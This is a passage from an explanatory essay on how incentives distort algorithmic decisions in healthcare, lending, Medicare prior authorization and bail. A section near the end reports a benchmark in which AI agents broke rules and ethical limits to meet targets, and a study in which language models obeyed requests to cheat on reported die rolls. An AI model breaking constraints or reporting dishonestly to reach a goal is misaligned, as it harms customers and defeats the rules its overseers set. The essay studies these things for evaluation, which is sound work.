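The study also simulates replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin are equally ill. This has a much larger effect, raising the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. (Mullainathan, in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides, gives 36.1% for what seems to be the same exercise.) The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was trying to predict, so it is a better measure of the size of the problem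 than of what a new label could achieve.

A newer method is meant to identify a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduces a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but not significantly when the label was chronic illness.

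### Fees hidden in a label

Poor access to care lowered the cost figures for Black patients. Fees can distort a label in the other direction by making treatment more common than the need for it. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) warns that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

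In an invented example, a health service has 200 places for an operation and wants to offer them to the patients who need it most. It has no direct record of need, so it trains a model on who had the operation in the past. Those operations took place at two clinics, one that paid its surgeons for each operation and one that paid them a salary.

| Patients (100 in each row) | Needed the operation | Had the operation |
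|---|---|---|
| Fee clinic, severe symptoms | 70 | 90 |
| Fee clinic, moderate symptoms | 20 | 80 |
| Salaried clinic, severe symptoms | 70 | 70 |
| Salaried clinic, moderate symptoms | 20 | 20 |

The model gives its highest scores to the fee clinic's patients, including those with moderate symptoms. If new patients resemble the old ones, 90 of the 200 people it selects will need the operation. Selecting the patients with severe symptoms at both clinics would include 140 people who need it.

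An ordinary accuracy test would favour the worse choice. Of the fee clinic's 200 patients, 170 had the operation, compared with 160 of the 200 patients with severe symptoms. The model is very good at predicting the past behaviour of surgeons who were responding to a fee.

Removing the clinic from the inputs would solve the problem here. The model would then learn only that 80% of patients with severe symptoms had the operation, compared with 50% of those with moderate symptoms, so it would pick the severe cases. It would predict operations less accurately but identify need better. The same thing can happen in criminal justice. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that arrests differ from actual offending in ways that are not random. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, adding people's neighbourhoods to the inputs may improve a model's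 predictions of arrests while making its predictions of crime less accurate.

Removing an input is unreliable, though, because a postcode or an insurer's name may reveal the clinic anyway. It would also fail if both clinics paid surgeons per operation and the surgeons favoured the most profitable patients. A label that fees can't easily influence is safer. For cataracts, this might be a measurement of the patient's eyesight before surgery.

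To check whether fees have affected a label, an evaluator can group past cases by how the decision-makers were paid. In the example, patients with moderate symptoms had surgery four times as often at the fee clinic. In real records, the fee clinic's patients might be sicker in ways the symptom categories miss, so the evaluator would need the same precautions as in any other study of pay.

Developers can prevent some of these mistakes by describing the ideal target before they look at what the data contain, as Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations, also calls for recording who chose the labels and how they produced them, and for flagging any label that is a proxy or depends on someone's discretion. Recording how the people who produced the labels were paid would also be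 useful.

### Loan officers who tried again

A well-chosen target doesn't help if the people who enter the data want a particular answer. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that had taken the lending decision away from its loan officers. An officer typed in an applicant's details, and software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The software rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off, and the officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change the details and ask for another rating.

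The officers had a reason to do this, because their bonus, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the volume and terms of their lending and not on defaults. The bank also ranked them against one another at least once a week. It checked a random sample of the paperwork, but only after making the loans.

In one case, an applicant for a €4,000 loan had debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The software rated the application 12, which failed because the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then corrected the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. Finally, the officer put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

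One such case could be an exception, so Berg and colleagues looked for a pattern in 242,011 applications between May 2008 and June 2010. If officers were only fixing typing errors, they should have done so about as often on either side of the cut-off. In 2008, when the cut-off was 14, applications that first received a 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, while those that first received a 15 averaged 3.23.

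The bank tightened the cut-off to 11 in January 2009 without lowering the officers' sales targets, and the jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off. Applications that first received an 11 now averaged 1.93 attempts, and those that first received a 12 averaged 2.76. Ratings of 12 had passed under the old rule, so officers had much less reason to try again. The borrowers' characteristics can't easily explain this shift.

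The repeated attempts also predicted defaults. The table shows the share of loans that defaulted within 12 months, among those whose final rating only just passed.

| Period and final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, rating 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| From January 2009, rating 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

At better ratings, the number of attempts made no significant difference. This counts against the explanation that people with complicated finances both need more corrections and default more, since that pattern would have appeared at other ratings too. Defaults were also more common when the officer made the attempts quickly, and when the changes reduced an applicant's recorded debts or expenses. An officer can leave out a debt without documentation, but needs proof to add income.

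An evaluator can run the same test on any system with a cut-off, given a log of every attempt that includes the details that changed. The signs of manipulation are a jump in attempts just on the failing side of the cut-off, which moves when the cut-off does, and worse outcomes among cases that needed several attempts to pass. The European bank's official records kept only the last attempt, so they would have hidden most of this. The researchers found the other attempts in a separate risk-management system that few of the officers knew about. The failure rate was 13% among last attempts and 20% among all attempts.

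The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers who were performing badly did more of it towards the end of the year. The study shows that a trial on carefully checked data can overstate how well a scoring system will work in a branch. The manipulated figures may also become training data for the next model. This danger is different from the one at the American bank, where a default model stopped working after the bonus changed what officers lent. The study doesn't show that the bank should have let officers use their own judgement, because it had no comparison group of officers who did.

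The bank could have let the software collect more of the inputs itself. Officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on inputs that officers couldn't edit, such as account activity.

### Weighting errors during training

Engineers often weight the loss function by how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems sensible to penalise the model 99 times as heavily for getting pneumonia cases wrong.

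The weight may reflect someone's private costs. Suppose patients would consider a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but a hospital that fears lawsuits sets the weight at 99. Under the earlier formula, this lowers the threshold for a diagnosis from about 4.8% (1/21) to 1% (1/100). An evaluator should therefore ask who chose the weight and whose losses it represents.

Even a correct weight can do harm if engineers apply it at the wrong stage. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with weighted errors did worse, even by the weighted standard, than models trained without weights and adjusted afterwards. The paper's explanation is that a model must both *learn* from the X-rays which patients are likely to be ill and *choose* an answer based on those likelihoods. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive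 for learning.

The usual loss for one case is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Weighting multiplies this by 99 for each pneumonia case. If the X-ray supports a probability q of pneumonia, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

| What the X-ray supports (q) | Prediction with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 30% | 98% |
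| 50% | 99% |
| 70% | 99.6% |

This works perfectly for choosing, because the prediction passes 50% exactly when the true risk passes 1%, the right threshold for a weight of 99. But across most of the table the prediction is close to 100% whatever the X-ray shows, so the model gains little by distinguishing a 30% risk from a 70% risk.

In an invented example, a model assigns the same risk to every patient in a group, half of whom have pneumonia. After more training, it splits them into two equal groups, with risks of 30% and 70%. The ordinary loss falls by 12%, but the weighted loss falls by only 6%. Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, so if a distinction reduces the loss by less, the model can end up worse at making it. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because engineers would have to reduce the size of each training step to compensate.

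Autor and colleagues tested this on a standard collection of chest X-rays. They trained one neural network with the 99-to-1 weights and another without them, then adjusted the second network's predictions using the formula above. On new X-rays, the second method's weighted loss was lower at every stage of training, and 6.96% lower on average over five runs. Its score for the final diagnoses, which gave the same extra weight to pneumonia, rose from 0.292 to 0.309.

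For three other chest conditions, the weighted loss fell by 1.4% to 6.2%, but the final diagnoses improved noticeably for only one. In a test on photographs, the loss fell by 27% when the extra weight was on cats and by 15% when it was on maple trees, although the final classifications hardly changed because they were already almost perfect. Weighting during training may therefore do little harm when users need only a yes or no, but more when they rely on the probabilities.

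The weights still have to be applied at some stage, because a model trained without them and left unadjusted did worse by the weighted standard than one trained with them. Autor and colleagues tested only image classification. Elkan suggested in 2001 that putting costs into training might make little difference, and earlier work on models with only two possible answers is broadly consistent with this. Near 0% and 100%, weighting strengthens the reward for learning, so it might help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

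A developer can check by training one model with weights and one without, adjusting the unweighted one, and comparing their weighted losses on cases that weren't used to train either. The adjustment relies on accurate probabilities, meaning that about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should turn out to be ill.

Adding the weight afterwards also makes it easier to see and change. A hospital that decides 99 is too high can replace it with 20 the same day, without retraining the model.

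### How far inspection goes

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that, with good regulation, these faults are easier to find and correct than a person's motives. The health programme supports their argument. The manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing the label, while the doctors who had the final say on enrolment corrected little of it. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

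People sometimes have stated targets too, such as a bonus formula, which an employer can read and change. But a judge's fear of bad press or a valuer's fear of losing work isn't written down anywhere.

Inspecting an algorithm's target leads to a correction only if a better measure exists and someone with the power to change the target wants to. The outcomes in court records often represent judges' goals poorly, so a new target there might only replace one poor proxy with another. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the software's inputs and predictions, and its manufacturer was willing to work with them, but they caution that other developers may not be so cooperative. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, existing rules give the people who build and buy algorithms only weak incentives to design them well. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg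 and colleagues, 2020) accordingly models a designer whose private objective may differ from the policymaker's view of social welfare.

People can sometimes find a fault in a secret algorithm, but the secrecy makes the fault hard to explain. A hospital that has its patients' scores and health records can compare the health of equally scored patients without seeing the seller's code. If it finds a gap, it may have to guess at the cause unless the contract requires the seller to disclose the label, which is the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. A patient who is refused a place can't make this comparison because they have only their own score.

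Complexity is a more serious obstacle with AI agents. Anyone can read the target of a model that predicts next year's medical costs. But if a bank instructs an AI agent to approve applicants who are likely to repay, that instruction isn't the target the developer trained the underlying language model on. Developers typically train such a model to predict text and then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, so there may be no label for creditworthiness to inspect. The bank can still give the agent old applications with known outcomes, change one detail at a time and see which changes affect its decisions. These tests can reveal faults in the cases the bank tries, but they can't establish what the agent will do with an application unlike any of them.

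## Checking who profits from the algorithm's decisions

A developer who trains a model on a poor proxy may have made an honest mistake, or may have chosen the proxy because the data were cheap or the resulting decisions bring in more money. If a clerk earns a bonus for refusing claims, replacing the clerk with software doesn't remove the incentive to refuse when the software's supplier also earns more from refusals. The change may make things worse, because the supplier's settings affect every claim, not just those one clerk handles.

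### Owners as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the organisations that design, buy and run decision systems are agents of the public. A government office is plainly an agent because it uses powers the public delegated to it. A private employer, landlord or lender is an agent for certain purposes, because laws such as those against discrimination govern how it treats people. The argument is more convincing for a contractor spending public money than for a private lender, which also has duties to its shareholders. Cofone and Strandburg leave open how far private organisations' duties to the public should extend.

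Automation moves discretion from the people who decide individual cases to the people who choose the data, the target and the supplier. Amazon built a program to screen CVs, partly to make hiring more neutral, and trained it on records of its past hiring. The program put women at a disadvantage. Individual managers had made the earlier biased decisions, and the designers' choice of training data then built that bias into all of the program's decisions. Amazon found the fault in testing and scrapped the program, so the case is better evidence that automation moves discretion than that owners exploit it.

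An algorithm's owners can serve themselves in two main ways. They can spend too little on accuracy, because outsiders can't tell how much better the system could have been. They can also work hard to avoid the errors that people notice and blame them for while neglecting the rest, as bail judges do when they fear bad press.

Secrecy makes it easier for an algorithm's owner to use a cheap or self-serving proxy. Owners usually defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a system they understood, or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these dangers can be real, but an owner with such a proxy to hide would give the same reasons. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a shorter version of the argument from the Institute for Ethics in AI, adds that the people who choose opacity are often the ones who benefit from it.

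They propose that a system's owner start by disclosing its *error profile*, which states how often the system wrongly refuses or wrongly approves people in each group it affects. Nobody can copy or cheat a model just by knowing that it wrongly refuses 12% of valid claims. If the profile looks suspicious, the owner should have to justify it and, if necessary, disclose more, perhaps only to a regulator.

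Breaking the profile down by group matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. In one of their examples, a system with a 10% error rate is right 97% of the time for one group and 65% of the time for another. These figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22% of cases.

### What a lopsided error profile proves

In an invented example, a model reviews 1,000 medical claims, of which 800 are valid and 200 are not. It wrongly refuses 12% of the valid claims and wrongly pays 2% of the invalid ones. That makes 96 wrongful refusals and 4 wrongful payments. (Cofone and Strandburg call a wrongful refusal a false negative, because they define a positive decision as one that benefits the applicant.)

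The model's overall error rate is only 10%, but 96 of the 292 claims it refuses, about a third, are valid. The profile therefore shows that the model's mistakes fall mainly on patients. To judge whether the model is set too strictly, an evaluator needs to know how it would perform at other settings. Suppose a more lenient setting would wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims and wrongly pay 10% of invalid ones.

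| Setting | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 96 | 4 | 292 |
| Lenient | 40 | 20 | 220 |

The strict setting prevents 16 wrongful payments but adds 56 wrongful refusals. It is better for the public only if a wrongful payment does at least 3.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (56/16). That is plausible for an operation that often injures people who don't need it, but hard to believe for a wheelchair repair.

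Suppose the model's owner earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and that patients get one in ten of the wrongful refusals overturned. The owner earns $28,240 under the strict setting and $21,600 under the lenient one. It would choose the strict setting for both a dangerous operation and a wheelchair repair, so we can't tell from the profile whether the owner chose it out of greed or concern for patients. Cofone and Strandburg call a lopsided profile a clue that is "not conclusive" and list innocent causes, such as one kind of error being more expensive to prevent.

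They go too far in saying that random errors should fall equally in both directions. Any system with a threshold will make more of one error than the other unless someone sets the threshold to equalise them. Equal errors don't prove that the system wasn't skewed in its owner's favour, either. For food stamps, they argue, the public would rather feed some families who don't qualify than turn away hungry ones, so a system that made both errors equally often would be too strict.

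Rare events can also make a tool's error profile look worse than it is. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding that at least 99.4% of the crime predictions the policing tool PredPol made were wrong. They blame this on police departments, which complain to the seller about missed crimes but not about false alarms. Those complaints may be part of the reason, but few places have a reported crime on any given day, so even a conscientiously designed tool would mostly raise false alarms.

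The error rates of the people the model would replace also matter. If human reviewers wrongly refused 20% of valid claims and wrongly paid 10% of invalid ones, they would make 160 mistakes of the first kind and 20 of the second. The model would do less harm than these reviewers even if its owner had set it to maximise fees. The owner's motive would still be a reason to demand the lenient setting.

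To measure the profile, an independent reviewer has to recheck a random sample of approvals and refusals, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute. In the example, patients overturn about 10 of the 292 refusals, so the owner could advertise that 97% of its refusals stood. If only patients with valid claims appealed, a critic could reply that 100% of appeals succeeded. Both figures are far from the true share of refusals that were wrong, which is 33%.

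### A fee for each refusal

Medicare's traditional programme has rarely required doctors to get permission before treating patients. On 1 January 2026, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For about a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, a doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and face a review before payment. One company in each state does the reviews with the help of AI.

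The companies earn a share of what Medicare doesn't spend. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS starts with the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the design, puts the companies' share at up to 20% of the savings. By contrast, CMS pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

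The fee doesn't depend directly on whether a refusal was right, as the possible outcomes of a request show.

| Outcome | Company | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Valid request, approved | no fee | gets treatment |
| Valid request, refused, approved on a later try | no fee, extra review costs | gets treatment late |
| Valid request, refused, doctor gives up | fee | goes without |
| Invalid request, approved | no fee | gets treatment that may be useless or harmful |
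| Invalid request, refused | fee | avoids that treatment |

The rules allow a fee only if the request fails Medicare's criteria. But if a doctor gives up on a valid request, CMS will learn of the mistake only if that case is audited. The fee schedule resembles the one in Broward County, where experts earned more for finding people incapacitated. By contrast, the federal rule on automated home valuations requires lenders to seek to avoid conflicts of interest.

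CMS has added several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and the company earns at most one fee per patient for a given service. It loses the fee if a later submission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns that CMS may expel companies that are often inaccurate. Doctors whose requests nearly always qualify are due to become exempt from review.

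Free resubmission is probably the strongest of these, because it makes a wrongful refusal costly whenever the doctor persists. Appeals protect fewer people than they seem to. Patients and doctors can appeal only a denied claim, and a claim exists only if the doctor has already provided the treatment, so a patient who cancels a procedure because they can't risk the bill cannot appeal.

Low scores for quality cut a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. Suppose a company earns $200 for each refusal and refuses 200 requests, for a total of $40,000. If it refused 230 and its fee fell by the full 10%, to $180, it would still earn $41,400. Any increase in refusals above about 11% outweighs the largest cut. Only the threat of expulsion, or of CMS withholding payment altogether, would then deter a company that cared only about its fees.

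### What WISeR has done so far

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects in October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out didn't decline, which makes it unlikely that something else in those states caused the drop.

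The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the effect on other services fell from 21% to 18%. The researchers think doctors may have learned the new requirements, the companies may have fixed early problems, or both. They couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary.

The study can't isolate the effect of the fee either, because all six states got the reviews and the fee at the same time. Requiring permission can reduce treatment even if the reviewer gains nothing, since some doctors won't bother to ask. To separate the two effects, CMS could pay companies the cost of their reviews in some states and a share of savings in others, then compare the refusals.

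Refusal rates are high in some places. EFF's records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. More than half of the requests that failed at first (22 of every 38) were therefore approved later.

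The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) notes that EFF's complaint contrasts these figures with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The comparison isn't fair, because CMS chose the WISeR services for their record of waste, so a careful reviewer should refuse more of them. Without an independent recheck of the files, no one can say how many of the refusals were wrong.

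Delays are better documented. In June, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported complaints from doctors and patients about errors and red tape, while officials defended advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and costs. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found a request that had been pending for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain as they waited.

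*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages in late October. They include letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson describes these letters in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, Arizona's had sent no decision letters, and CMS questioned Virtix about its "denial patterns". Hanson points out that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

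Most of these failures look more like underinvestment than attempts to earn fees. The company earns nothing from a request that sits in a queue. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which would have earned it no fees. Virtix's refusals are easier to explain by the fee, but they could also result from a strict reading of the rules or poor paperwork from doctors.

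Comparing Medicare's bills before and after WISeR began in January would credit WISeR with savings from a separate price cap on skin substitutes, which CMS introduced the same day. Skin substitutes, used to treat wounds, account for most spending on the services WISeR covers. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in that spending largely to rising prices, which advance approval doesn't change. The cap set the price at $127.14 per square centimetre, and Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that officials expected it to save nearly $20 billion a year.

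A fair comparison is between WISeR and Medicare's existing incentives. Doctors earn a fee for each injection, and higher fees lead them to provide more elective care. WISeR sets a company that gains from refusing against a doctor who gains from treating. The two distortions may partly cancel out, but they may also lead to an expensive contest. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) warns that if both insurers and doctors automate under present incentives, they may exchange more requests and refusals without lowering costs. An even better comparison would be with a reformed scheme that paid reviewers a flat fee and penalised both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

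Congress may end the trial before anyone makes that comparison. GAO decided in May that CMS should have submitted the trial to Congress before starting it. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. But the law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and opponents could use its replacement to cut off the trial's funding.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In Medicare Advantage, the insurer profits when it refuses to cover care, because the government pays it a largely fixed amount for each member and it keeps much of what it doesn't spend. Raza, Gerke and Silcox write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that reports of blanket refusals made with AI have increased and led to class actions and congressional investigations.

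The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool's estimates to cut off care against doctors' advice, pressed staff to stay close to those estimates, and knew that most patients would never appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care.

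The complaint's most quoted figure, an error rate of 90%, rests on the allegation that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals could all have been correct or all have been wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which suggests that the true rate is below 90%. But the same figures would mean that wrongful refusals cost the insurer almost nothing, since hardly anyone would challenge them.

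In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, since the insurer had said in its own documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so he did not find that nH Predict was inaccurate or that it decided anyone's care.

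A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, a period in which the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but the increase could also have come from a change in policy or in patients. The figures also don't show how many of the refused patients needed the care.

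### AI agents with targets

The owners in these cases want money. When a company gives an AI agent a target, the agent may also break rules to reach it, although it has no salary to lose or bonus to spend.

Li, Fung and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, first released in December 2025. They gave AI agents 40 simulated workplace tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with rules or ethical limits. Each task had two versions, one that explicitly told the agent to achieve the result and one in which the target only created pressure to do so. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. When the researchers separately asked models to judge such actions, the models often recognised them as wrong.

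This looks like the conduct of a salesperson who knowingly forges a signature to meet a quota. The result is much the same for the customer, but the remedy may be different because a bank can change a salesperson's pay, while an AI agent's response to a target comes from its training and instructions. Results varied widely between models, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem. The benchmark doesn't show whether AI agents are worse than employees, because no people did the same tasks, and the researchers designed the tasks to create a conflict. The models tested are also about a year old.

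In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, no more than 16% were honest.

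Vague goals apparently let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Of the research on AI agents, this experiment comes closest to the situation of a company that reviews claims for a share of the savings. Its managers could profit from wrongful refusals without ordering any, by telling the system to find more savings. But the stakes in the experiment were small, and a company has lawyers, auditors and a reputation, which the anonymous participants lacked.

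In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to either a person or a language model. They didn't always ask the machine to cheat more often than the person, but the machines were far more likely than people to obey a request to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An owner who automates a clerk's job may therefore lose a safeguard, because a clerk can refuse an improper order. The models tested are now well out of date, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current models, but the finding about people's own behaviour should hold for longer.

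A company may also use a team of AI agents. In a sales office, new staff can learn from colleagues which rules they can ignore. If AI agents picked up shortcuts from one another in the same way, an evaluator who tested one agent alone could miss the problem. And if agents copied a teammate's shortcut even when it brought no reward, removing the target might not stop cheating that had already started.

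For a claims reviewer built from AI agents, a better test would use old claims that independent clinicians have already judged. The evaluator would run the agents with and without the savings target, both individually and in the teams the company plans to use, and compare how many valid claims they refuse. The evaluator can give the same model the same files and change only the target, whereas researchers who study human bonuses have to find a comparison group and hope it is similar enough.

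## Accounting for the humans who keep the final say

Medicare's contractors can't refuse a request until a licensed clinician has reviewed it. Most of the systems in this debate work similarly: the algorithm advises and a person decides. An evaluator therefore has to judge the two together, since how well each does alone is a poor guide to how well they do together. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people using the algorithm. People using the algorithm did best in only 16 of the articles.

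People may misunderstand advice or follow it inconsistently, but advice can also change their incentives. A doctor who skips a test that the software recommended has more to fear from a lawsuit than a doctor who never received a recommendation. A simulation that combines an algorithm's predictions with people's old decisions does not account for this change.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

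Courts often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky introduced them at different times, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses that gap to isolate the effect of the recommendations.

From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored arrested people on a checklist of 12 questions, such as whether they had another case pending. Totals of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of booking, an officer phoned a judge and could report the risk level, but not the points. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to demand money bail.

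In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

The legislature was asking judges for a big change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4.

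If recommendations matter only as information, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, because judges could already hear the risk levels. If recommendations also reduce the blame for a visible mistake, judges should have become more lenient towards people at low and moderate risk, but not towards those at high risk. Under the earlier threshold formula, the judge in the first section bore a private loss of 40 for a failure and detained anyone whose risk was above 2.4%. If pointing to the legislature's advice reduced that loss to 9, the threshold would rise to 10%, even with the same estimate of each person's risk.

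Albright first compared about 131,000 cases over time. Relative to high-risk cases, lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%.

The second comparison used the cut-off between moderate and high risk. People who scored 13 were about as risky as people who scored 14, but only those who scored 13 received the recommendation. Before the law took effect, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it, partly because "high risk" sounds worse than "moderate risk". Afterward, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. That is an increase of 6.2 percentage points, compared with a base of 16% for people who scored 14.

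The law also made officers report the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to levels they previously hadn't been given. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where people on both sides got the same recommendation. The jump in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. The recommendation therefore made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in these marginal cases.

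Another check used people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Leniency towards them also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though a judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low risk.

### Shared blame and other explanations

These results are hard to explain if recommendations only convey predictions. They fit the theory of shared blame. Albright explains in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, that the legislature may take some of the blame for a lenient choice. But the study didn't measure blame. Judges may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. The recommendation may even have given them new information, since a judge can't tell from the word "moderate" how likely someone is to miss court, and a law that recommends release implies that the chance is fairly low.

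In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright presents the results as consistent with reduced liability for judges. In the current abstract, Albright writes more cautiously that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

A more direct test would vary how much blame judges face. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* comes close by studying bail judges in competitive partisan elections. It found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A judge who fears blame would behave this way, since a release against the algorithm's advice is especially hard to defend. But some elected judges become harsher before a vote even without an algorithm, so the recommendation may not have been the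 cause.

### Advice that is costly to ignore

In Kentucky, the recommendation may have corrected a threshold that fear of blame had distorted. The same pressure does harm when the decision-maker's threshold was right to begin with. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model someone who shares the public's goals but pays an extra personal cost, Δ, for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. The cost might be an audit, public criticism or simply a sharper sense of loss. After a recommendation to detain, the judge's threshold is

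cD / (cD + cR + Δ)

With the earlier social costs of 1 for a needless detention and 4 for a failure, the right threshold is 20%. An extra cost of 5 for a failure lowers the judge's threshold to 10%. Suppose a judge learns in court that the defendant has just started a steady job and, combining this with the algorithm's advice, puts the risk at 15%. The judge should release the defendant but detains him, so the court loses the information it kept a human judge to provide.

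McLaughlin and Spiess propose two changes to the algorithm. If people are reluctant to overrule one kind of recommendation, the algorithm should give it less often. A court's software, for example, would require stronger evidence than usual before recommending detention. The algorithm could also give no recommendation when it is unsure. The judge would then know that the case was borderline and could use private knowledge without having to overrule a recommendation.

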